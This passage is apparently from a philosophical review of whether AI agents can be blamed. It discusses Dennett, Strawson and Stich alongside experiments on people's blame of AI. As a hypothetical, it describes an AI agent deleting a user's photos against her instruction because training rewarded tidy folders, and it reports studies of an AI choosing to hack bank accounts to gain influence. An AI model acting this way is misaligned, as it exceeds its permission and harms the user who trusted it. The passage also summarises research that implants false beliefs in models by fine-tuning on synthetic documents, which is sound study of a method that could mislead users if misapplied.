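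Semler nevertheless thinks existing AI systems are not moral agents. In her view, they cannot act intentionally because they lack mental states, and they have only minimal moral competence. She also distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are responsible for what they do. With this distinction, someone could say that the agent wronged the woman by deleting her pictures but is not to blame. But Semler thinks current systems are far from meeting the conditions for either kind of agency.

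Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, also denies that consciousness is necessary. He argues that functionally sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love even if it felt nothing, and that it would then deserve moral concern. But something can be an appropriate object of love without being an appropriate object of resentment, as a newborn is to its parents. So even if Antill is right about love, we would need a further argument to show that resenting such a system could be fitting.

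The strongest reason to think that resentment requires a conscious target is the response that a resentful person wants. Macnamara held that a proper response to blame typically includes guilt, and guilt is unpleasant. If the agent feels nothing, it apologises without the pang of guilt that the woman would expect from a human assistant. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, argues that we cannot simply infer from a machine's lack of feelings that it has no emotions. A machine might have a state that keeps its attention on the harm it did, moves it to make repairs and stops it from doing the same again. Whether this counts as guilt depends on what we want guilt for. The state would be enough if the woman wants the agent to recognise what it did and behave differently, but the agent would have to be conscious if she wants it to feel the weight of what it did, as she does.

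These philosophers often agree that current systems are not accountable and disagree about why.

| Disputed premise | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive attitudes are out of place if a system is not conscious | Tollon treats the absence of consciousness in current AI as enough for his case | Antill thinks a non-conscious system could be an appropriate object of some of them |
| A system without feelings cannot be sorry | Van der Rijt and colleagues say that a model that outputs "I'm sorry" cannot thereby be sorry | Vaidya thinks a lack of feelings does not settle whether a machine has emotions |
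| The right functional organisation is not enough for moral agency | Keshet also requires states that have meaning for the system itself | Semler thinks an AI system could qualify by having the right capacities |
| Current models have no beliefs | Semler says they have no mental states of any kind | Frankish ascribes millions of beliefs to them |

Experiments can help settle the last of these disputes and show how well models respond to moral reasons, but they help much less with consciousness. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that rival theories look for different signs of consciousness, and that signs that work for humans and animals may not mean the same thing in a machine. In a 2020 survey cited by *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), 50.22% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious,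 and 22.03% rejected it or leaned against it. If Semler is right, the woman could eventually use further tests of how models handle complaints and reasons to decide whether to resent an agent. But if accountability requires consciousness, she still would not know whether to resent an agent that passed all of those tests.

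## Does knowing how a model was trained cancel blame?

The developer of the agent that deleted the woman's photographs could perhaps explain the deletion without mentioning the agent's beliefs. Suppose the developer rewarded the agent during post-training for leaving folders tidy, and deleting whatever looked like a duplicate was an easy way to earn the reward. When the woman hears this, she may feel she has nothing left to resent. The agent told her it took the folder for a duplicate, but its training seems to explain the deletion on its own, so citing the agent's reasons seems to add nothing.

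Philosophers had already raised this objection about people. John Hospers wrote in 1958 that the more we know about the causes of a person's behaviour, the more we tend to exempt that person from responsibility. Norman Malcolm argued ten years later that a complete neurophysiological theory of behaviour would refute explanations by purpose. Dennett quoted both in *Mechanism and Responsibility* and gave an example that seems to support them. A man never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects the man has made a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of his brain, which rules out both explanations. The man had no reason for avoiding the word, so nobody can hold him responsible for avoiding it.

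### The calculator that had to answer 108

Dennett answers by returning to the desk calculator whose designer was no mathematician. To predict from her blueprints whether it will give 108 for 18 times 6, he has to stop assuming that it multiplies correctly, since that is what he is trying to find out. If someone has dropped the calculator, he also has to stop assuming that it works as designed. But he can stop relying on an assumption without denying it. If the circuits make 108 inevitable, the answer is still correct, and a person's response can likewise be reasonable even if its causes made it inevitable.

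Because the lesion example is so simple, it seems to prove that a physical explanation of behaviour makes a person's reasons irrelevant. One sentence about the lesion explains the man's silence without mentioning anything he knew or wanted. Dennett asks us to imagine instead a physiologist who hands over twenty volumes of fine print on how a man's brain controls his behaviour. Those volumes would presumably have to describe how the man takes in facts and weighs them, so they would not make his reasons irrelevant.

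Dennett's other example is the wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket as food for her grubs, drags it to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. Dennett imagines improving her with a new subroutine for every such trick. However clever she became, some further situation would still show that her behaviour was mechanical. The same is true of any finite mechanism, including a human being, but this shows only that people are imperfectly rational.

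On this view, a mechanical explanation does not displace a rational one, but it can predict lapses that the assumption of rationality would miss. The developer's account of the photo agent, for example, predicts that the agent will delete folders that merely look alike, where a sensible assistant would compare the files. But if a user had two identical folders and asked the agent to remove one, the same training would explain that deletion equally well, and there would be nothing wrong with it. So explaining a deletion by the agent's training does not by itself show that the agent was unresponsive to reasons.

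### Information and short-circuits

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that behaviour is rational only if a relevant consideration could change it, and concluded that the state of a man's glands could not determine rational behaviour. Dennett replied that presenting an argument is itself a cause, since it sets air in motion, vibrates an eardrum and changes the listener's brain. Even if a chain of causes led someone to act, an argument might still have dissuaded him, because it would have changed the chain. The reply applies easily to a language model, whose calculations depend on what the user writes.

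Words can also cause behaviour without working as an argument. If I creep up behind you and yell "flinch, please!", you will flinch, but not because you are complying with my request. For Dennett, responsibility depends mainly on whether an input affects someone as information or by short-circuiting their judgement. A man who acts on a forged document has received false information. We excuse him if he had good grounds for trusting it, and we would judge a driver the same way if a storm had carried off a stop sign. By contrast, if a scientist discovered that flashing the alphabet at a certain speed made a man believe that Mao was God, the flashing would bypass his judgement altogether, as would a brain haemorrhage with the same effect.

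Prompts can be classified this way too. A user who poses as a pharmacist to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot has given it false information. If a meaningless string of characters made the chatbot give the same instructions, that would be a short-circuit.

Training is harder to classify. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a document, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make that text more probable, and the model has no chance to reject it as false. This resembles a short-circuit, but pre-training works the same way, so an exemption on these grounds would cover everything the model does. Small children also pick up manners and prejudices before they can assess them, and we do not exempt them for life. Dennett's next examples suggest that the origin of a belief matters less than what its holder can do with it now.

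### Tom's brother in Cleveland

Dennett tells three stories about Tom, an only child. In each, someone has tampered with Tom's brain so that he believes he has an older brother in Cleveland.

In the first story, Tom mentions the brother at a party, and another guest asks for the brother's name. Tom is baffled, because no name or face comes to mind and he remembers growing up as an only child, so he drops the belief. Dennett would hold this Tom responsible for anything rash he did before dropping it, because rational people should check their beliefs before doing anything important.

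In the second, Tom answers "Sam" and tells stories from their childhood. The tampering has given him a whole network of beliefs and erased others that would contradict them. Whether he is to blame for acting on them depends on how well they fit together. Tom is excused if a reasonable man taking normal care could not have uncovered the fraud.

In the third case, Tom insists that he has a brother but can say nothing about him, while admitting that he is an only child. Nobody can reason with him about it, and Dennett exempts him on grounds of insanity.

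Dennett also imagines a benevolent surgeon who implants in hardened criminals the belief that honesty is the best policy. If they can still weigh evidence for and against the belief, the surgeon has in effect made a suggestion and removed the prejudices that kept them from accepting it. They are then responsible citizens, or can become so. If they are rigidly obsessive about honesty, it may be safe to release them, but Dennett considers them less than responsible agents. The only way to tell which has happened is to try to shake the belief, and that is hard because there is little good evidence against honesty.

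Dennett draws a principle from these cases that covers desires and intentions as well as beliefs. A person with an implanted attitude is not responsible for where it leads him if it is "fixed and obsessive", but he is responsible for keeping it if relevant considerations could change or inhibit it. The criminals may still be responsible even though they acquired their belief by short-circuit, so whether a person's attitude is now open to reasons matters more than whether he acquired it in a bad way.

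Some fixed attitudes are admirable, however. No argument would persuade a decent woman to torture a child, and nobody thinks this makes her less responsible. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports that language models' positions on disputed claims, such as whether charity is better than social security, shift noticeably when the user supplies arguments for or against them. Their positions on claims about child abuse hardly change, which the paper attributes to safety training. This firmness could be something like the woman's conviction or just a reflex. One test would be to have a teacher ask the model how to recognise the signs of abuse. A model with just a reflex might refuse because of the topic, while one responsive to the reasons against abuse would help her.

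### Testing a trained habit

To apply the principle to the photo agent, the developer would have to vary what the user tells it. Checking whether the agent complies is not enough, since a sycophantic model complies with anything. The table compares a tidying habit that responds to reasons with one that never changes and one that changes after any objection.

| What the user says | Open to reasons | Rigid | Merely pliable |
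|---|---|---|---|
| The folders look alike but hold different pictures | Keeps both | Deletes one | Keeps both |
| The folders are identical and she wants one removed | Checks, then deletes one | Deletes one | Deletes one |
| Her friends are sure the folders are identical, though the files differ | Checks and keeps both | Deletes one | Deletes one |

No single row separates all three agents. The first row distinguishes the rigid agent, but only the third, in which the user offers a poor reason, distinguishes the pliable one.

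The closest experiment to the Tom stories concerns facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, by fine-tuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents written as though the claim were true, mixed with ordinary web text. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the belief over four turns of conversation. Most of the plausible beliefs survived both tests. Much like the second Tom, the fine-tuned models had a whole story to draw on, and they often tried to persuade the second model by citing details from the invented documents.

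Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the researchers asserted a falsehood only in the prompt, the model often abandoned it under pressure, as the first Tom does.

The cake belief's resistance to challenge does not necessarily exempt the model from blame for burnt cakes. A person who had read 40,000 documents recommending 450°F would also be slow to change his mind when a stranger disagreed. Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to challenge as a sign of genuine belief, and people keep most of what they know when someone argues with them. On Dennett's account, the more relevant excuse may therefore be the second Tom's, that a reasonable believer could not have discovered the fraud.

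Another result points more towards rigidity. The researchers gave similar beliefs to Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions. The extra reasoning made almost no difference. In one case the model noted that 350°F was the common advice and chose 450°F anyway. It rarely reversed an answer it had settled on early in its reasoning. A stronger test would be to let the model bake the cake, or at least read the results of a trial, and see whether it changes its answer.

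Dennett also wondered whether a surgeon could insert a single belief without wrecking the rest of Tom's reason. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found some such damage in a smaller model. After fine-tuning on one false fact, the model was worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. Its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so it was much less confused than the third Tom. They also trained a model to accept whatever fact appeared in a special part of its prompt. When a user said that authoritative sources disagreed, this model gave up these beliefs more readily than models fine-tuned on each fact did. The user named no sources, so the model may simply have been pliable.

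The photo agent's habit is more like a trait than a belief about cakes, and traits can carry over to other situations. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote each set of reactions as if it held a particular belief about itself, such as that it was incapable. On factual questions that both kinds of model could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the "capable" ones. They were also more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong.

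The trained belief is as broad as the second Tom's false memories, but it also slightly resembles the wasp's behavior, because Wu and colleagues found that it was largely independent of the situation. If a sense of incapacity is no stronger after a failed exam than after an ordinary bus ride, it isn't responding to evidence of incapacity. They did not test whether contrary evidence could dislodge the belief, so their study doesn't answer Dennett's question.

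The best evidence on how models respond to moral arguments is discouraging, though the positions tested were planted in the prompt rather than by fine-tuning. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, recorded their answers on a seven-point scale, and then presented an argument for a different answer. The models moved 30–50% of the way toward a nearby position but only 7–24% of the way toward a distant one. Differences in argument quality explained little of this.

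The supposed source of a view also mattered. GPT-4o adopted a planted position 91% of the time when the prompt attributed it to GPT-4o's own earlier answer, 44% when the source was the user, and 17% when it was another AI. The effect was much weaker in newer models. When the researchers followed up with a counterargument, the eight models kept between 26% and 86% of the positions they had adopted, and seven of them kept fewer than half.

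Wang and Koch call this resistance "inherited rather than rational", because closeness, ownership and the number of supporters are not evidence. That is slightly too strong, since learning that you reached a different verdict yesterday gives you some reason to think again. But in one comparison, removing the word "your" from the prompt cut GPT-4o's rate of adoption from 81% to 13%. It is hard to see how one word could carry that much information, so it seems to have bypassed the model's reasoning.

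The experiments therefore don't support a single verdict on trained dispositions. Some change in response to argument, some persist despite it, and some change with features of the prompt that have little to do with reasons. The woman would need to test her own agent's tidying habit, and knowing how the developer trained it would help her choose the tests.

### Stich's objection

Dennett's reconciliation depends on his account of belief, which the philosopher Stephen Stich thought was the wrong one for the purpose. Stich makes two objections relevant to blame in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), an essay first published in the early 1980s.

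First, blame often depends on ordinary failures of reasoning, while Dennett's predictor starts from what an ideally rational system would believe. Oscar, a safety engineer, allows an operation that causes an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a warning, but nobody could have known that the data implied it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Oscar therefore has an excellent excuse. But if we described him as an ideally rational believer, who would accept everything that follows from his beliefs, we would have to say that he knew about the danger.

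Stich contrasts him with Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto says he remembered the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. This does not excuse him. Stich argues that we would suspect a hidden motive, because we understand other people's lapses by comparing them with our own, and this one is too strange to understand that way.

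Dennett can largely answer the first complaint by letting the predictor assume less than perfect rationality, as he often did. But Otto's case helps explain why a model's training matters to the people it harms. An agent that reads "do not delete anything" and then deletes a folder has failed much as Otto did, and the woman might well suspect something sinister. Knowing that training rewarded the agent for tidy folders gives her another explanation and removes some of her grounds for seeing malice, though it does not show that the agent can't respond to reasons.

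Stich's second complaint is about Dennett's early view that beliefs are convenient fictions for predicting behaviour, which need not correspond to anything inside the system. This view protected responsibility from brain science, since no discovery about the brain could show that people lack beliefs in that sense. Yet Dennett admitted in a 1980 reply to Stich that we would have to think again if some "people" turned out to be puppets that Martians controlled remotely. Stich points out that the puppets would be as predictable as before. If we would stop regarding them as moral agents, then the beliefs that matter to morality must be more than aids to prediction. He concedes that he can't offer much of an argument for this "hunch".

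Puttergill (1997) reaches a similar conclusion in *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*. He accepts that Dennett's kind of explanation is compatible with a mechanical one, but thinks that people who blame someone want "the buck" to stop with that person, and that they treat the person's reasons as real causes of the action. The first demand would rule out blaming anyone, because no one who had parents or teachers is the ultimate source of their own character. It is more reasonable to demand that the person's reasons really caused the action.

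Dennett's own test partly answers this objection. To find out whether an input worked as information or by short-circuit, we have to know how it produced its effect, and we can't learn that from successful prediction alone. We could predict a flinch perfectly and still not know whether it was obedience. The test therefore relies on facts about what happens inside a system, whatever Dennett said about beliefs in general. If a Martian hears our arguments and decides how the puppet will answer, we are reasoning with the Martian.

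Researchers can examine a language model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to use this activity to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes could still pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, which looked just like things the model really knew. Even when the probes detect a difference, it doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehood, since the difference might come from the unusual documents used in training. Still, someone who shares Stich's hunch can ask for this kind of evidence before deciding whether a model has the beliefs that blame requires.

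### Rigid or incapable?

Strawson also denied that a causal explanation cancels blame, but for a different reason. He argued that we take the objective stance toward a deranged person because the person's condition leaves them incapable, in some or all respects, of ordinary relationships with other people, not because something caused their behaviour.

Both philosophers would therefore tell the woman that "the developer trained it to do that" is not enough to let the agent off. Dennett would have her check whether relevant considerations could have changed the particular disposition that did the harm, while Strawson would have her check whether the agent could be a partner in a relationship. If the agent passes every test in the table, its tidying habit is open to reasons, so the habit gives Dennett no ground for exempting it, though he also set other conditions for responsibility. For Strawson,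 an agent could weigh every fact about the folders correctly and still be incapable of the sort of relationship in which the woman could quarrel with it or forgive it.

Dennett and Strawson differ less over the reverse case, a system that could take part in such relationships but had one obsession that no argument could change. Dennett would exempt it from blame for whatever the obsession led it to do. Strawson could agree, because he counted "purely compulsive behaviour" among his exempting pleas and accepted that an incapacity could be partial.

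Dennett and Strawson also differ over how an agent's past affects blame. Dennett's reformed criminals can be responsible despite what the surgeon did to them. Strawson's list of pleas includes "His mind has been systematically perverted", and he thought that seeing someone as unlucky in his upbringing tends to move us toward the objective stance. People may go easier on a man who recruits others into the cult he grew up in, even if he can now follow every argument against it. If a company fine-tuned an honest assistant to deceive its customers, the plea about a perverted mind would fit rather well. It would fit less well if the developer had trained the model to deceive from the beginning, because there would have been no earlier, sounder mind to pervert.

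## Do people who see a mind in a machine also blame it?

Dennett suspected that people who predict a machine as an agent may find it psychologically irresistible to treat it as a person as well, although nothing obliges them to. Psychologists can test this. If the tendency is strong, people who ascribe more knowledge, intention or feeling to a machine should also blame it more when it does harm, and experimentally increasing what they ascribe to it should increase their blame.

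### A robot pollutes the groundwater

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Participants read that Jarvis was an employee, a company or an AI robot that made its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether it made people ill or heavy rain washed it away. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether he knew he would pollute the water and whether he wanted to.

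On the whole, people ascribed as much knowledge and desire to the robot as to the employee or the company. They might have been speaking loosely. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) quotes the observation that someone may say her robot lawnmower wants to avoid the trees without thinking that it has a mind. Stuart and Kneer tested this by also offering weaker wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, or "knew" about it, with the quotation marks included. Participants favoured the weaker wordings no more for the robot than for the human.

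Blame depended mainly on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.219), and the kind of agent for about 4%. The difference between agents appeared mostly when people fell ill. Participants then blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. Oddly, they also blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when no one was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone is hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible and who can learn from the blame or serve as a warning to others.

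Telling people that a robot knew what it was doing made them blame it more, as it would with a human. But when people were actually harmed, the robot received less blame than a human who was seen as having nearly the same state of mind. These results don't fully separate blame from perceived state of mind, because in the version where Jarvis knew and people fell ill, participants also rated the robot's knowledge somewhat lower than the employee's.

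### A hobby, a dog and a favourite film

Stuart and Kneer told participants what the robot knew, while Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, measured how much mind people already saw in an AI and then tried to increase it. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as a photo service that tagged pictures of Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's mind on a seven-point scale and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned the AI only 7.8%, but each extra point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 more percentage points of responsibility.

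In the second study, some of the 163 participants read that the AI in the story was a tall 30-year-old called Tay who hikes, likes coffee and has a dog. This description raised the average rating of the AI's mind from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7, and of its fault from 2.4 to 3.0. The effect on blame was small (a Cohen's f² of 0.03), and the programmers' fault was rated at about 6 with or without the description. In the third study, with 101 people, a similar description raised the AI's share of responsibility from 5.8% to 10.2%, about a third of a standard deviation. That result is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which doesn't allow for the possibility that the description reduced blame. The description also included a statement that the AI could make intentional decisions, which bears on blame much more directly than personal details such as having a dog.

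Even when an AI plays a larger role in a story, people who see more mind in it don't always blame it more. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each considered two cases in which generative AI contributed to some harm, and divided the legal fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% put some fault on the AI in at least one case. One juror gave 65% of the fault to a system that had deleted a business's data "without checking with anyone first", which is very similar to the complaint about the deleted photographs. Yet jurors who saw more planning and self-control in AI assigned it barely more fault (a correlation of 0.12), as did those who saw more pain and pleasure in it (0.11). The corresponding correlations in Joo's first study were 0.36 and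 0.39.

The mock jurors, though, rated the AI systems they use in daily life, not the ones in the cases. A juror might think that her own chatbot plans nothing but that the agent that wiped a company's files planned a lot. Two-thirds of the jurors also gave the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure, so these ratings varied too little for us to learn much from them about blame.

It is also hard to change one part of a perceived mind without changing the rest. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments, with 2,702 people in total, about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. In the first, 254 people read either that Corion sets its own goals and turns itself on, or that it can do neither. Those who read about the autonomous Corion rated its mind about 28 points higher on a 100-point scale and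 thought it more able to feel. In the second, 256 people read either that Corion has feelings and sensations or that it has none. Those who read that it has feelings rated its mind about 45 points higher and thought it more autonomous, by 1.6 standard deviations. Researchers who give an AI a dog and a love of coffee to study blame are therefore probably changing several beliefs at once.

In Pauketat and colleagues' story, Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime, but participants did not say whether they blamed it too. They said how people should treat AI systems in general and how threatening such systems are. Reading about the autonomous Corion made them somewhat more inclined to think that AI deserves respect and fair treatment (by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations) and slightly more inclined to see it as harmful. These results don't show whether people blame AI, because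 someone could want robots to have legal safeguards, or to be banned, without resenting them.

### Who decided to rob the bank?

Blame may depend more on how much a machine decided for itself than on how humanlike its mind seems. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In one version the user tells the AI to hack them, and in another he only tells it to make money and the AI chooses to hack. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party could foresee the losses and how much blame each deserved. The table gives the average ratings for whoever did the hacking.

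| Who hacked the accounts | Who chose the method | Foresight | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The user | 52 | 47 |
| Human | The AI that gave the orders | 76 | 87 |
| AI | The AI itself | 69 | 74 |
| Human | The human himself | 81 | 94 |

People saw more foresight in the AI when it chose the method, and they blamed it more. They saw even more foresight in a human who did the same thing, and blamed the human more than the AI. In both comparisons, blame differed more than perceived foresight did. In a later experiment with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that drew up the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the AI rather than the user chose the method, blame of the language model rose from 48 to 70, but its perceived foresight rose only from 50 to 57, which may have been due to chance.

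Participants did not blame an AI more when it had a more ambitious mind. In one version, the AI reasoned that money would give it influence over society and set out to get some without being instructed to. Participants rated its blame at 73, about the same as for the AI that had chosen only the method.

Earlier work on robots is just as mixed. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) makes a philosophical argument about robot errors and reports no new experiment, but it collects conflicting findings from other studies. In one experiment, people blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and an autonomous robot almost as much as a human. In another, people gave more responsibility to human, computer or robot partners when they saw less agency in them. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes a third, in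 which people gave an autonomous robot more blame and more credit even when its autonomy had made no difference to the result.

Stedtler and Leventi think that how much people blame a robot may also depend on whom it resembles. They cite an experiment in which men interrupted voice assistants more often than women did, and preferred apologies from one with a female voice. If people expect women to smooth things over, they may be quicker to blame a machine with a woman's voice when it doesn't. An experiment that varied only how much mind a machine seems to have would not detect any such effect.

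### Measuring the intentional stance

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do, so a rating of how much mind a machine has is a rather poor measure of it. Agnieszka Wykowska's group in Genoa has tried to measure the stance more directly. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each story had a slider under it, with a mechanical explanation at one end (such as that the robot was calibrating) and a mental one at the other (such as that it was curious).

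On a scale where 0 is wholly mechanical and 100 wholly mental, the average answer was 40.7. Averages for single stories ran from 10 to 78, although the same robot appeared in every story. Among the 89 people who had no experience with robots, 62 leaned toward mechanical explanations overall and 27 toward mental ones. These 89 people also tended to move the slider toward one end instead of leaving it near the middle. That fits Dennett's view that people switch between the stances, depending on which works in the case.

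The group has since revised the questionnaire in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* examines whether pupil dilation, a sign of mental effort, predicts which stance people will take. None of this work measures blame. Even the questionnaire asks people to explain a scene they have already looked at, whereas Dennett's chess player has to predict what will happen next.

Saying that a machine has a mind seems to be a separate habit from predicting its behavior as an agent's. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites evidence that people's performance on indirect tests, such as predicting what a robot will do or where it will wrongly look for something, mostly does not match what they say about its mind. A person might predict a robot's actions from its goals and still answer "not at all" when asked whether it is aware of anything. Joo's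 results therefore connect blame with the opinion that an AI has a mind. Whether blame is also connected with the intentional stance is still open. A researcher could test this fairly easily by giving the same people the iCub questionnaire, a prediction task and a question about blame.

### Calling it a calculator and praising its work

What people say about AI can also differ from how they behave toward it. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, held three workshops in which 22 researchers used chatbots to analyse interview transcripts. They compared the chat logs with what participants said about AI in surveys and discussions. One participant described AI as a car to be driven and worried about failing to master it, but wrote "Excellent work!" to the chatbot. Another compared using AI to riding a bike, then asked the chatbot what would happen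 with a different theoretical approach, as one might ask a colleague. In the group sessions, some participants were surprised that others "humanize the agents".

Gulay and colleagues think the systems themselves make it hard for people to relate to them in one consistent way. They do not think that these people were confused or ought to bring their words and behaviour into line. Fourteen of the participants mostly gave the chatbot orders or coached it. The workshops did not measure blame. The findings come from a close reading of a small number of conversations, so they do not show how common the mismatch is.

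Politeness to AI is fairly rare in ordinary use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified how users addressed an AI in 250,000 conversations as blunt in 81.5% of them, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,684 people became less polite to an AI over a single session. In a much smaller experiment it also describes, with 25 people, those who spoke to ChatGPT aloud were more polite than those who typed, and also thought it more conscious. They may have been more polite because it seemed conscious, or people may simply say "please" more often when they talk than when they type.

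Tone is an uncertain guide to anyone's stance. "Excellent work!" may express gratitude, or it may be a habit or a way to get more of the same. Someone who writes curt commands to a chatbot may write to her colleagues the same way, and she can still resent those colleagues. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, about 66% of participants stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions, consciousness or autonomy. Gulay and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that those participants would treat a chatbot as if it lacked these qualities, or that people who thank one secretly believe it means well.

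### Blaming the machine for its makers

When people blame an AI, they may have its makers in mind. A mock juror in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave an AI 35% of the fault for deleting files, but added that the AI could delete them only because the company's settings allowed it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by asking jurors to divide the fault twice. Before the second division, they told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear any fault. If the jurors had blamed the AI as a stand-in for the company, they should have moved the AI's share to the company. The table shows how three jurors who had started from the same division responded in a case about a leaked manuscript.

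| Division of fault (%) | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| A juror who moved the AI's share to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| A juror who spread it in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| A juror who turned on the victim and the user | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 of the answers that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. In 71 of these, the victim's or the user's share of the blame rose when the AI was left out. Many of those jurors may just have scaled up everyone's share without much thought, but in 26 answers the victim or the user got a larger share than scaling would give. Most jurors, then, probably did not treat the AI as just another name for the company.

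Carro and Lagnado found a similar pattern when they added a developer to the bank story, one who had released the AI either without testing it or despite the test results. Participants judged the developer harshly. They judged the user less harshly than when the story had no developer, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They seemed willing to blame both the developer and the AI.

Joo worried about the opposite danger, that companies could escape blame by giving their products a personality. In the first and third studies, participants blamed the company less when they saw more mind in the AI. But they had to divide 100% of the blame among the parties, so giving the AI a larger share meant giving the others less. In the second study, participants rated each party separately, and blame of the company did not fall. Joo therefore treats scapegoating as a possibility and advises caution.

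### Is anybody angry?

Strawson was interested in resentment, but a person can assign 20% of the fault to something without feeling anything. Nguyen and colleagues trained their jurors to apply legal tests, such as whether the harm would have happened anyway. Joo defines blame as assigning responsibility and says that anger may behave differently. In the second study, the people who read about Tay and his dog blamed the AI more than the other participants did, but did not like or trust it any less. If they had resented it, we would expect them to like it less.

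A few studies measure emotions. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* had people judge decisions about whom to sacrifice in a crash. Who made the decision had no significant effect on anger or gratitude overall, but its effect varied with the moral principle behind the decision. This interaction accounted for about 19% of the remaining variation in gratitude and 5% in anger. Because the participants were onlookers to an imaginary accident, the study at best measures indignation on someone else's behalf.

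*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) comes closer to measuring resentment. Participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye, and the chatbot replied. They then rated how angry, aggravated and mad they had felt right after the reply. These ratings concern something that happened to the participants themselves, which is an advantage over imagined scenarios like the one about potato fields. But the ratings don't identify the target of the anger. Users might be angry with the chatbot, with the company that designed it to answer that way, or with themselves for having stayed so long.

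Real messages are no easier to interpret. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes frustrated messages to ChatGPT, including "thats still wrong" and "ur wrong", and grateful ones, including "Thank you and have a great day!" In the frustrated messages quoted, users complain about mistakes, but none accuses ChatGPT of not caring. That accusation would distinguish resentment from the irritation people feel at a jammed printer.

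People do sometimes ascribe ill will to machines. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people turn down gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. But avoiding a robot does not show that they blame it, since someone who takes the objective stance toward a swindler can also decline his gifts without resenting him.

### Does blame make people see a mind?

Most of these experiments assume that people first decide what a machine knew or wanted and then decide how much to blame it, but the order can also be reversed. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in 2003 with a story about a company chairman who starts a programme for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment and not caring. When the programme harms the environment, most people say he harmed it intentionally, but when it helps, most say he did not help it intentionally, though his attitude was the same.

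*Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* found that emotional information about a robot can increase how intentional people think it is, and warns that people may then wrongly hold it responsible. Moral judgement can also affect how people see a machine that is harmed. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* discusses evidence that people tend to see more mind in things they think it is wrong to harm.

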